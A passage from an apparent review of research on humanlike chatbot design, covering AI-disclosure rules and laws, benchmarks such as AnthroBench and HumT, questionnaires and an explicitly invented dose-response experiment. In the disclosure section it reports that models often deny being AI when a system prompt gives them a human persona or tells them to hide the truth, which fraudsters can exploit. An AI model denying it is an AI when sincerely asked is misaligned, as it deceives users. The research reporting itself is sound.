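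Some companies have published rules on what their models may claim about themselves. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not state confidently that they have subjective experiences, or that they lack them. This rule clearly excludes "I am conscious", but it is harder to apply to "I'm so sorry to hear that", which one user may read as politeness and another as an expression of real feeling.

### Turning the cues down

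A developer who wants fewer social responses can use the same controls in reverse. Removing claims of feeling is probably the best place to start. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instructed their friendly chatbot not to claim feelings, and it seemed no more conscious than the plain one. But they didn't test a version that was allowed to claim emotions, so it's unclear how much the rule helped.

Making a chatbot's whole style colder worsens users' experience, but less than one might expect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people with the cold versions enjoyed the conversations less, particularly at first. They also missed a small lift in mood, about 2.5 points out of 100, which shrank over the month. They found the chatbot just as helpful, and their emotional and social health at the end was no different. These are averages for the general population, though, and someone who talks to a chatbot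 because she has nobody else may lose much more. Some people also felt worse after their goodbyes, which suggests that a chatbot can be too cold.

No setting will stop social responses altogether. Some people respond socially even to robot vacuum cleaners, which have very few conversational cues. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, mention a survey of 8,000 people with robot vacuums, in which more than half had named theirs. Of those, 63% said it had a personality. The manufacturer ran the survey, and the sample wasn't representative.

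Developers can easily add reminders that a chatbot is a machine. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) note in *Disclosure by Design* that Character.AI and Claude both display such labels, but that people stop noticing labels they see all the time. Even when people notice them, reminders may have little effect, because people like the woman who thanked a chatbot for her spreadsheet formula already know they are talking to a machine.

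Labeling a chatbot as an AI should matter more where people could mistake it for a human, as Kleinert et al.'s experiment on closeness suggests. Repeated reminders that it is an AI might also work by interrupting the conversation, regardless of their content. A trial could test this by giving some users of a companion app a reminder every half hour, others a message about the weather just as often, and the rest no messages.

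### Disclosure on request and the law

Gausen and colleagues prefer that a chatbot admit to being an AI whenever someone sincerely asks. Their rule separates identity from role. A companion character may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because it can play that role, but it must not answer yes to "Are you a human?" People who enjoy role-play could then keep the illusion until they chose to break it. The rule would also work on the telephone, where there is no screen to show a label.

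Current models don't reliably disclose that they are AI when users ask. Gausen and colleagues ran 7,000 tests in text and 42,000 in speech. Models usually disclosed this when the system prompt contained only an instruction to be helpful. They did so much less often when it gave them a human character to play, and in some cases hardly ever when it included an instruction to hide the truth. The results also varied between companies, and between text and speech. A fraudster can write the instruction to lie, so disclosure fails most often where a user has the best reason to ask. The researchers want developers to build disclosure into the model through training, or through filters that deployers can't easily remove.

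The law mostly regulates what people are told about a chatbot. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, and California's BOT Act forbids using a disguised bot to sell things or influence votes. Gausen and colleagues point out that neither gives much guidance on disclosure during a live conversation. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike AI services that included a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous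 use.

### Arguments for and against humanlike design

Supporters say that humanlike chatbots are easier to use, more comforting and better at helping people learn. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 works on the ethics of such chatbots. Some defend them for similar reasons, for instance that a formal interface intimidates some people, but most focus on risks such as deception and excessive reliance. They also raise an incentive problem, since the company profits when people keep talking while its users bear any harm. Few of the works connect their arguments to measured effects.

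The measured benefits are mostly to people's enjoyment. In three experiments with 395 people, Dregger and colleagues found that a chatbot's designed personality affected satisfaction, social presence and people's intention to keep using it. Continued use is good if the chatbot is teaching someone Spanish, but not if it keeps her up until three in the morning. Evidence of practical help is weaker, since Kirk and colleagues' warm versions seemed no more helpful than the cold ones, and the friendly NAVI's success may not have come from its tone.

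The usual argument against humanlike design is that it makes people trust a machine too much. The two largest experiments on humanlike cues found no effect on trust, but trust can become misplaced even if it doesn't increase. For example, if a pharmacy's chatbot becomes warmer and makes more mistakes, customers who trust it as much as before will trust it too much.

The evidence on dependence is weaker, since the best trial lasted only a month and measured dependence mainly by asking people whether they were sad. In that trial, warmth increased attachment but didn't improve participants' health, so a company can't justify a very warm chatbot by assuming that lonely people will benefit.

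The pharmacy could still instruct its chatbot to be friendly when a customer is upset and plain when answering questions about doses, and forbid it to claim feelings in either case. Before launch, the pharmacy should test the chatbot with messages from customers who are both distressed and wrong about their medicine, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did especially badly with messages of this kind.

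## Measuring the cues and people's responses to them

The pharmacy should check that its chatbot has become friendlier before asking whether customers respond well to the change. It therefore needs to measure how much of a cue the chatbot produces and, separately, what people do, feel or believe when they use it.

Showing that tuning a chatbot worked requires measuring both the cues in its replies and people's responses to them. Suppose a pharmacy tunes its chatbot to be warmer, and customers then thank it more often. Without examining the replies, the pharmacy can't rule out that customers are responding to longer replies rather than warmer ones. Finding twice as many kind phrases in the replies would show that the text changed, but the pharmacy would still have to study customers to learn whether the change affected them.

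### Counting cues by hand

The simplest way to measure a cue is to define it and have people mark which messages contain it. Even careful people may disagree, for example, about whether "I'm sorry to hear that" is a claim of emotion.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how often people do disagree. They were building AnthroBench, a test of how humanlike chatbots' replies are, and had 37 professional raters look for 13 behaviours in 924 chatbot messages. Three raters judged each message. Raw agreement can mislead, because raters who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

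alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters did no better than chance. (The chance figures in this table follow from the other two columns.)

| Behaviour | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming a personal history | 87% | 67% | 0.62 |
| Validating the user's feelings or opinions | 70% | 59% | 0.27 |
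| Showing empathy | 56% | 50% | 0.11 |
| Referring to a friendship or romance with the user | 96% | 95% | 0.10 |

The raters agreed 96% of the time about references to a friendship or romance, but only because such references were rare. On empathy, they agreed barely more often than they would have by tossing coins. The researchers note that other studies of subjective ratings found similar levels of agreement. That isn't very reassuring, since empathy is a cue developers often want to adjust. If the raters' errors are random, an average over thousands of messages can still show a large change, but the label on any single message is unreliable.

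### Models that question and judge other models

People are also slow and expensive, so AnthroBench uses language models both to talk to the chatbot and to label its replies:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions meant to draw out humanlike behaviour, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A model adapted each one to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout, which made 960 openings.
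2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, plays the user. It starts a conversation with each opening and continues for five turns.
3. Three other models act as judges. They read each of the chatbot's 4,800 replies along with a definition of one behaviour, and say whether the reply shows it. Each judge answers three times, and its most common answer counts.
4. The benchmark records the behaviour as present if at least two judges found it.

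The benchmark covers 14 behaviours. A simple word count finds the pronouns, and the judges look for the other 13.

| Category | Behaviours |
| --- | --- |
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
| Claims to inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to a body | Having a body, moving, sensing |
| Building a relationship | Empathy, validation, relating to the user's experiences, referring to a friendship or romance with the user |

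The researchers tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four behaved similarly. They rarely claimed to have a body, but each used first-person pronouns and validated the user in more than half of its messages. Humanlike behaviour was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test with only one question would miss many of them. A reply was also more likely to contain humanlike behaviour if the previous one did. The researchers suggest that rare behaviours may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation. But the simulated user may also have prompted more humanlike behaviour by asking a follow-up question, for example about a childhood the chatbot claimed to have had.

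These figures don't measure how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot personal questions during everyday tasks. The judges also had difficulty with empathy, as people did. Their weighted precision, measured against the human majority, was above 0.85 for most behaviours but only 0.64 for empathy.

### Checking the benchmark against people

To test whether AnthroBench scores relate to what people perceive, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They told one version that it was sentient and had a body, emotions and personal relationships. They told the other that it had none of these, and forbade it to say "I" or show empathy. Testing with AnthroBench confirmed that the two versions behaved very differently. The experiment therefore includes the two measurements a claim about tuning needs,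 one of the model's behavior and one of people's perceptions of it.

On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the first version 4.00 on average and the second 3.25. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person rating the first version gave a higher score than one rating the second about 71% of the time, equivalent to a *d* of nearly 0.8. This is more than twice the effect in the two largest experiments on humanlike chatbots, probably because those chatbots never claimed to have a family.

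The participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph. A program called AnthroScore then estimated how much better "he" or "she" would fit than "it" in place of the words for the chatbot. The researchers report a significant difference in the expected direction. However, their test statistic implies that people in the first group scored higher only about 52% of the time, which would not be significant with groups of this size. They may have left some descriptions out of the analysis. As reported, the descriptions add almost nothing to the strong support that the ratings give the benchmark.

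The two versions differed in all 14 behaviours, so the experiment can't show which behaviours mattered. It also doesn't show that people would notice the much smaller differences between commercial models.

### An audit with nine cues

In a June 2026 audit, *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues applied a shorter version of this list to about 1.1 million replies. They collected 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit communities linked to seven countries, had three models answer them, and used Llama 3.1 8B to check the replies for nine cues: personal relationships, personal history, explicit relationship status, desires, agency, emotions, validation, empathy and relatability.

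The audit dropped claims to a body, partly on the grounds that a judge couldn't reliably verify them from text alone. This is a strange reason, because AnthroBench's raters agreed much more about claims to physical movement (alpha of 0.55) than about empathy, which the audit kept. The other reason, that such claims are rare, is more convincing.

Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 replies and accepted between 83% and 100% of them, depending on the cue. Acceptance was lowest for validation, at 83% and 87%. For empathy it was 94% and 95%, which seems far better than AnthroBench's result.

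AnthroBench's check was the more demanding of the two, though, because its raters had to decide for themselves. Pawar and colleagues showed people each label and asked whether it was correct, and it is easy to accept a label that looks reasonable. Rare cues also inflate a judge's accuracy. If only three of the 150 replies mention a personal history, a judge that always answers "no" will be right 98% of the time. Pawar and colleagues avoided Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, because it is unreliable when a cue is rare, but simple accuracy is misleading in that case too. A better check would have people label replies without seeing the judge's answer, using a sample in which about half the replies contain the cue.

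In the audit, cues also tended to occur together. Models were more likely to sound empathetic when they wrote as if they belonged to the country in question ("Here we usually take our shoes off"). A developer who wants a chatbot to sound more local may therefore make it more empathetic by accident.

### A score based on probability

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure humanlike tone without defining separate cues. Their score, HumT, depends on whether a piece of text seems more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said". GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, supplies the probabilities. For a text *s*:

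HumT(s) = log [ (P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)) / P("It said" + s) ]

In an invented example, GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" a probability of 4 in a billion, "She said Hello!" 2 in a billion, and "It said Hello!" 1.5 in a billion. The score is the natural logarithm of 6 / 1.5, or log 4, which is about 1.4. For a line of computer code, the three probabilities might be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, which gives log 0.5, or about −0.7. A positive score means that the text sounds more like a particular person talking.

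HumT takes little compute and gives a graded score rather than a judge's yes or no. Its scores also match people's judgments reasonably well. Four students sorted texts by whether they seemed to come from a humanlike source. The students mostly agreed (kappa above 0.6), and the texts they called humanlike had higher HumT scores. However, they already knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what counts as humanlike. The score also depends only on the first 300 characters, so an emotional outburst at the end of a long reply wouldn't affect it.

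The more serious limitation is that a single number can't show which cue has changed. Cheng and colleagues built a similar score for social closeness from phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". In chatbot replies, its correlation with HumT was 0.87. Some of that correlation may arise because GPT-2 produced both scores, but intimate and humanlike language clearly overlap a lot. An experimenter who raises HumT has probably also made the chatbot more familiar and informal.

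In datasets with more than 400,000 examples, Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to prefer replies with lower HumT scores. The differences were small. In one dataset, rejected replies averaged 0.08 and preferred replies 0.04, a difference of about 4% in the underlying ratio. (The paper's example swaps these two figures, which contradicts its conclusion.) The exception was greetings, where people tended to prefer more humanlike replies. But someone who prefers the more informative of two answers isn't necessarily less inclined to treat the chatbot as a social partner.

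Cheng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the one with the lower HumT score. The training lowered the model's HumT scores. People preferred the new model's replies 40% of the time and the original's 36%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers asked only which reply people preferred, so it is unknown whether the new model also seemed less human to them.

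Using the same score to select the training examples and to judge the result also makes success more likely. An independent check matters because automatic scores can differ from people's impressions. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study with three chatbots, found that an automatic measure of anthropomorphism and people's ratings were "not well aligned".

### Asking people

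Questionnaires are the usual way to measure presence and attribution. The first row of this table comes from the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for use with robots. The other rows show typical wording:

| What the question measures | Sample item |
| --- | --- |
| Human-likeness | Rate the chatbot from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like) |
| Social presence | "It felt as if someone was there with me" (1 to 7) |
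| Mind: agency | "How capable is it of making plans?" |
| Mind: experience | "How capable is it of feeling pain?" |

*Living up to the chatbot hype* (Araujo, 2018) measured social presence to test the effects of a chatbot's name, its language style and the way the researchers introduced it. Questions about a machine's mind need to separate agency (the ability to plan and act) from experience (the ability to sense and feel). According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people credit AI systems with moderate agency but very little experience, a difference that a single question about whether a chatbot "has a mind" would hide.

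The Godspeed questionnaire combines some of these. AnthroBench used four of its items, on which people rated the chatbot from fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, and artificial to lifelike. It left out an item that assumes a body. The version of the chatbot that denied having feelings still averaged 3.23 for consciousness, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some people may have thought it was conscious, but others probably meant that it was alert and kept up with the conversation. The average of the four items mixes such answers with judgements about style.

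Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*, separate people's perceptions of a text chatbot into three dimensions. Their analysis of responses from 373 people divided each dimension further:

| Dimension | What its indirect questions measure |
| --- | --- |
| Appearance | A general impression, and specific humanlike features |
| Capacity | Feeling and desiring, communicating, choosing, thinking |
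| Personality | Competence, warmth, morality |

A direct question asks how humanlike the chatbot is on one of these dimensions, while an indirect one might ask how warm it is. Ischen and colleagues recommend using both because someone can call a chatbot warm without judging it to be human. They also tested how much the social cues common in customer-service chatbots affect each dimension.

Their division helps explain earlier results. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' friendly chatbot seemed more humanlike but no more conscious, which is easier to understand if human-likeness has more than one part and slang affects the impression of a personality but not the impression of a capacity to feel. A claim such as "It makes me sad that you failed" would probably affect the impression of feeling but not of personality, but an experimenter would have to vary the two cues separately to find out.

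### Watching what people do

An experimenter can measure how often people thank a chatbot, how much they tell it about themselves, or how long they spend returning a favour, which Fogg and Nass measured using the colour palette task. These measures still need interpretation. For example, word count is a poor measure of disclosure, because someone can write three paragraphs about her commute without revealing anything intimate. It is better to have people rate how intimate each message is without knowing which version of the chatbot prompted it.

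Counts also need to be compared with how people treat each other, because chatbot users may seem polite when considered alone. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, cite a study of customer-service conversations in which people were 14.5% less polite to assistants based on language models than to human agents. That study examined only the first message, so it can't show whether people became more polite later.

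Some measures rely on mistakes people make about each other. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 students in German-speaking countries short scenes with a chatbot. In one version of a scene, a student, Hannah, asks the chatbot, Frankie, whether the cafeteria is open. Frankie says yes, but Hannah finds the doors locked and tells it in a neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." In the other version, she gets her lunch and says the same words sincerely.

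The chatbot, Frankie, has no way of knowing about the locked doors. Yet when participants knew that a remark was sarcastic, they were more likely to say that Frankie would take it as sarcastic. They also tended to expect it to apologize rather than reply cheerfully. The psychologist Boaz Keysar had found, using similar scenes, that people overestimate other people's insight in the same way.

I don't think this shows that the students attributed a mind to the chatbot. Someone who knows that a remark is sarcastic may find it hard to imagine it sounding sincere to any listener. The experiment also had no human listener for comparison. If people made the mistake as often about an answering machine, it would mostly reflect the limits of their imagination rather than how they see chatbots.

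### Matching the partner's language

People in conversation often start to use language in similar ways, and researchers can measure this in chat logs without asking anyone a question. Chen and colleagues did so with 1,319 conversations between users and GPT-4o. They counted function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, because these depend less on the topic than nouns do. For each category:

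similarity = 1 − |user's rate − chatbot's rate|

If "you" and "your" make up 6% of a chatbot's message and 4% of the user's next one, the similarity is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Any two messages in English will be fairly similar, so Chen and colleagues also compared each user's message with a random chatbot message from a different conversation, which serves much the same purpose as a yoked control. If those words made up 1% of the random message, the similarity would be 0.97, and only the extra 0.01 could reflect something about this particular conversation.

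Chatbots also imitate their users, so similarity alone doesn't show who has adapted to whom. Chen and colleagues measured adaptation in both directions. GPT-4o matched its users strongly from the start and then levelled off, while users gradually moved towards its use of personal pronouns. This gradual change was significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.003) but not quite in another version of the analysis with different random messages (*p* = 0.056). The result generally held when they repeated the main analysis with ten sets of random messages.

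It is unclear whether this is a social response. In 500 telephone conversations between people, the speakers' function words became slightly less alike over time, though the evidence for that was also borderline. If growing similarity were a sign of treating someone as a social partner, people should show it with each other too. Users may just be repeating words they recently read.

### Measuring use over months

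Minutes of use are an ambiguous measure of whether a response lasts, although long-term use seems the most natural measure and companies already record it. People keep using chatbots for different reasons. Some, like those in the trial by Fang and colleagues, have agreed to use one every day. Others stay because they are angry, as some did when a companion app tried to stop them leaving. Someone who opens a chatbot every morning to write invoices may have no social response to it.

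Researchers would learn more from seeing who comes back once nobody is paying them, and what they come back for. They should also track people who stop using the machine. If emotional language drives away half the users and delights the rest, average satisfaction among those who remain will rise.

### An invented test with four levels

The following test and all its numbers are invented. A company has a chatbot that coaches people for their first five-kilometre run. The company wants to know whether first-person emotional language ("I was so happy to read that!") makes people treat the chatbot more socially.

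The company randomly assigns 1,200 new users to four versions of the chatbot, 300 to each. It instructs the model to include emotional statements in none, two, four or eight of every ten replies, depending on the version. A judge model counts how many each version produces. Two people also label a sample of replies, without knowing which version each came from, to check the judge's counts. At the end of a 20-minute session, the company records whether each user thanks the chatbot or says goodbye. On a separate page, users then rate from 1 to 7 how far they felt that someone was there.

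| Statements requested | Statements produced | Words per reply | Average presence | Said thanks or goodbye |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 3.60 | 30% |
| 2 | 2 | 95 | 4.02 | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 110 | 4.20 | 36% |
| 8 | 6 | 125 | 4.14 | 39% |

The output check turns out to matter, because the model produced only six statements when the company asked for eight. With *x* as the number it produced, this dose-response curve fits the ratings:

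presence = 3.60 + 0.27x − 0.03x²

The curve peaks where x = 0.27 / (2 × 0.03) = 4.5. If the company had used the numbers it requested, the peak would have appeared at about 5.5. (The invented ratings lie exactly on the curve. Real ones wouldn't.)

If the standard deviation is 1.5, going from no statements to four raises presence by 0.4 standard deviations (*d* = 0.4). The drop from 4.20 to 4.14 is half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The company can conclude that the benefit shrinks as emotion increases, but it can't yet say that too much emotion puts people off.

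The behaviour follows a straight line:

share who said thanks or goodbye = 30% + 1.5x percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 points per statement, so the effect is probably real, though it could be very small. Thanks and goodbyes were still increasing at six statements, but presence had stopped rising by then. A company that wanted people to feel accompanied would therefore stop at around four or five statements, but it would use more if it counted only thank-yous.

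Both curves could still be misleading because the replies also got 15 words longer at each step, and no statistical adjustment can separate two perfectly correlated cues. The company needs a fifth group whose chatbot writes 125 words per reply without emotional language. If 36% of that group say thanks or goodbye, length accounts for six of the nine percentage points, and emotional language for at most the other three.

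Users may also guess what the company hopes to find and let that influence their answers, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just read "I was so happy!" several times and is then asked whether it felt as if someone was there can probably work out the expected answer. This should distort the rating more than the thank-yous, because nobody had mentioned thanking when users did it. Petrasch and Jucks reduced the risk by telling participants only that their study was about general perceptions of chatbots, and by mixing in scenes without sarcasm. The running company could similarly add questions about the training advice. At the end, it could also ask users what they thought the test was for, and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different ratings.

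Responses to a cue may change as its novelty wears off. A runner may like it when a coaching chatbot first says it is proud of her, but be annoyed by it by the third week. In the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth lost much of its appeal over a month, so the company should repeat both measurements after four weeks and include everyone it originally assigned. If the four groups then thank the chatbot equally often, the differences in the first session were a reaction to novelty.

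### Strong responses and attachment

If runners still thanked the chatbot after a year and missed it on holiday, that would not establish that they were attached to it in the psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concludes that people can form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment.

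In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, finds separation painful, and explores the world more confidently because of the relationship. People can feel that somebody is there, enjoy their company, or use an app every day without being attached in this sense. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% felt moderate or high social support from it. That is some evidence that they turned to it for comfort, but it doesn't show whether they explored the world more confidently because of it.

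The review's original search records did not survive, so the team had to reconstruct its selection of studies. The team doesn't claim the selection is complete, and may have missed better studies.

Other reviews have found similar confusion over dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* identified eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five borrowed their approach from addiction research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questions about craving and withdrawal may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. Someone who panics when ChatGPT is down an hour before a deadline would score highly on such questions, but a broken printer might upset her just as much. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported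 findings* reserves the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or harm to a person's life. Affection and frequent use do not establish either.

A newer questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, focuses more on the relationship. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed its 15 items in five studies with 1,259 people. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, it measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and the view that AI deserves respect or moral consideration. A person could apparently score highly on all three without being distressed by separation, so the scale covers less than the word "attachment" implies.

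Some researchers think AI companions inspire unusually strong attachment. Harvard's summary calls them "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, constantly affirm users and are unlikely to reject them. In one study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. But closeness is only part of attachment, and people who keep using Replika are presumably the ones who like it most.

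The best evidence for attachment probably comes from how users react when a companion chatbot changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. Grief resembles separation distress more closely than a high closeness rating does. But people also grieve when a television series ends, and some of these users may have been mourning a product they liked better than its replacement.

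Taking away people's companion chatbots to study their grief would be hard to justify, but companies already change these chatbots and often release an update to some users before others. If an update changed the chatbot's personality and the company chose the early group at random, researchers could compare the two groups while only one had the new personality. They could ask whom people had turned to after a bad day, and whether those with the altered companion had switched to another equally capable chatbot.
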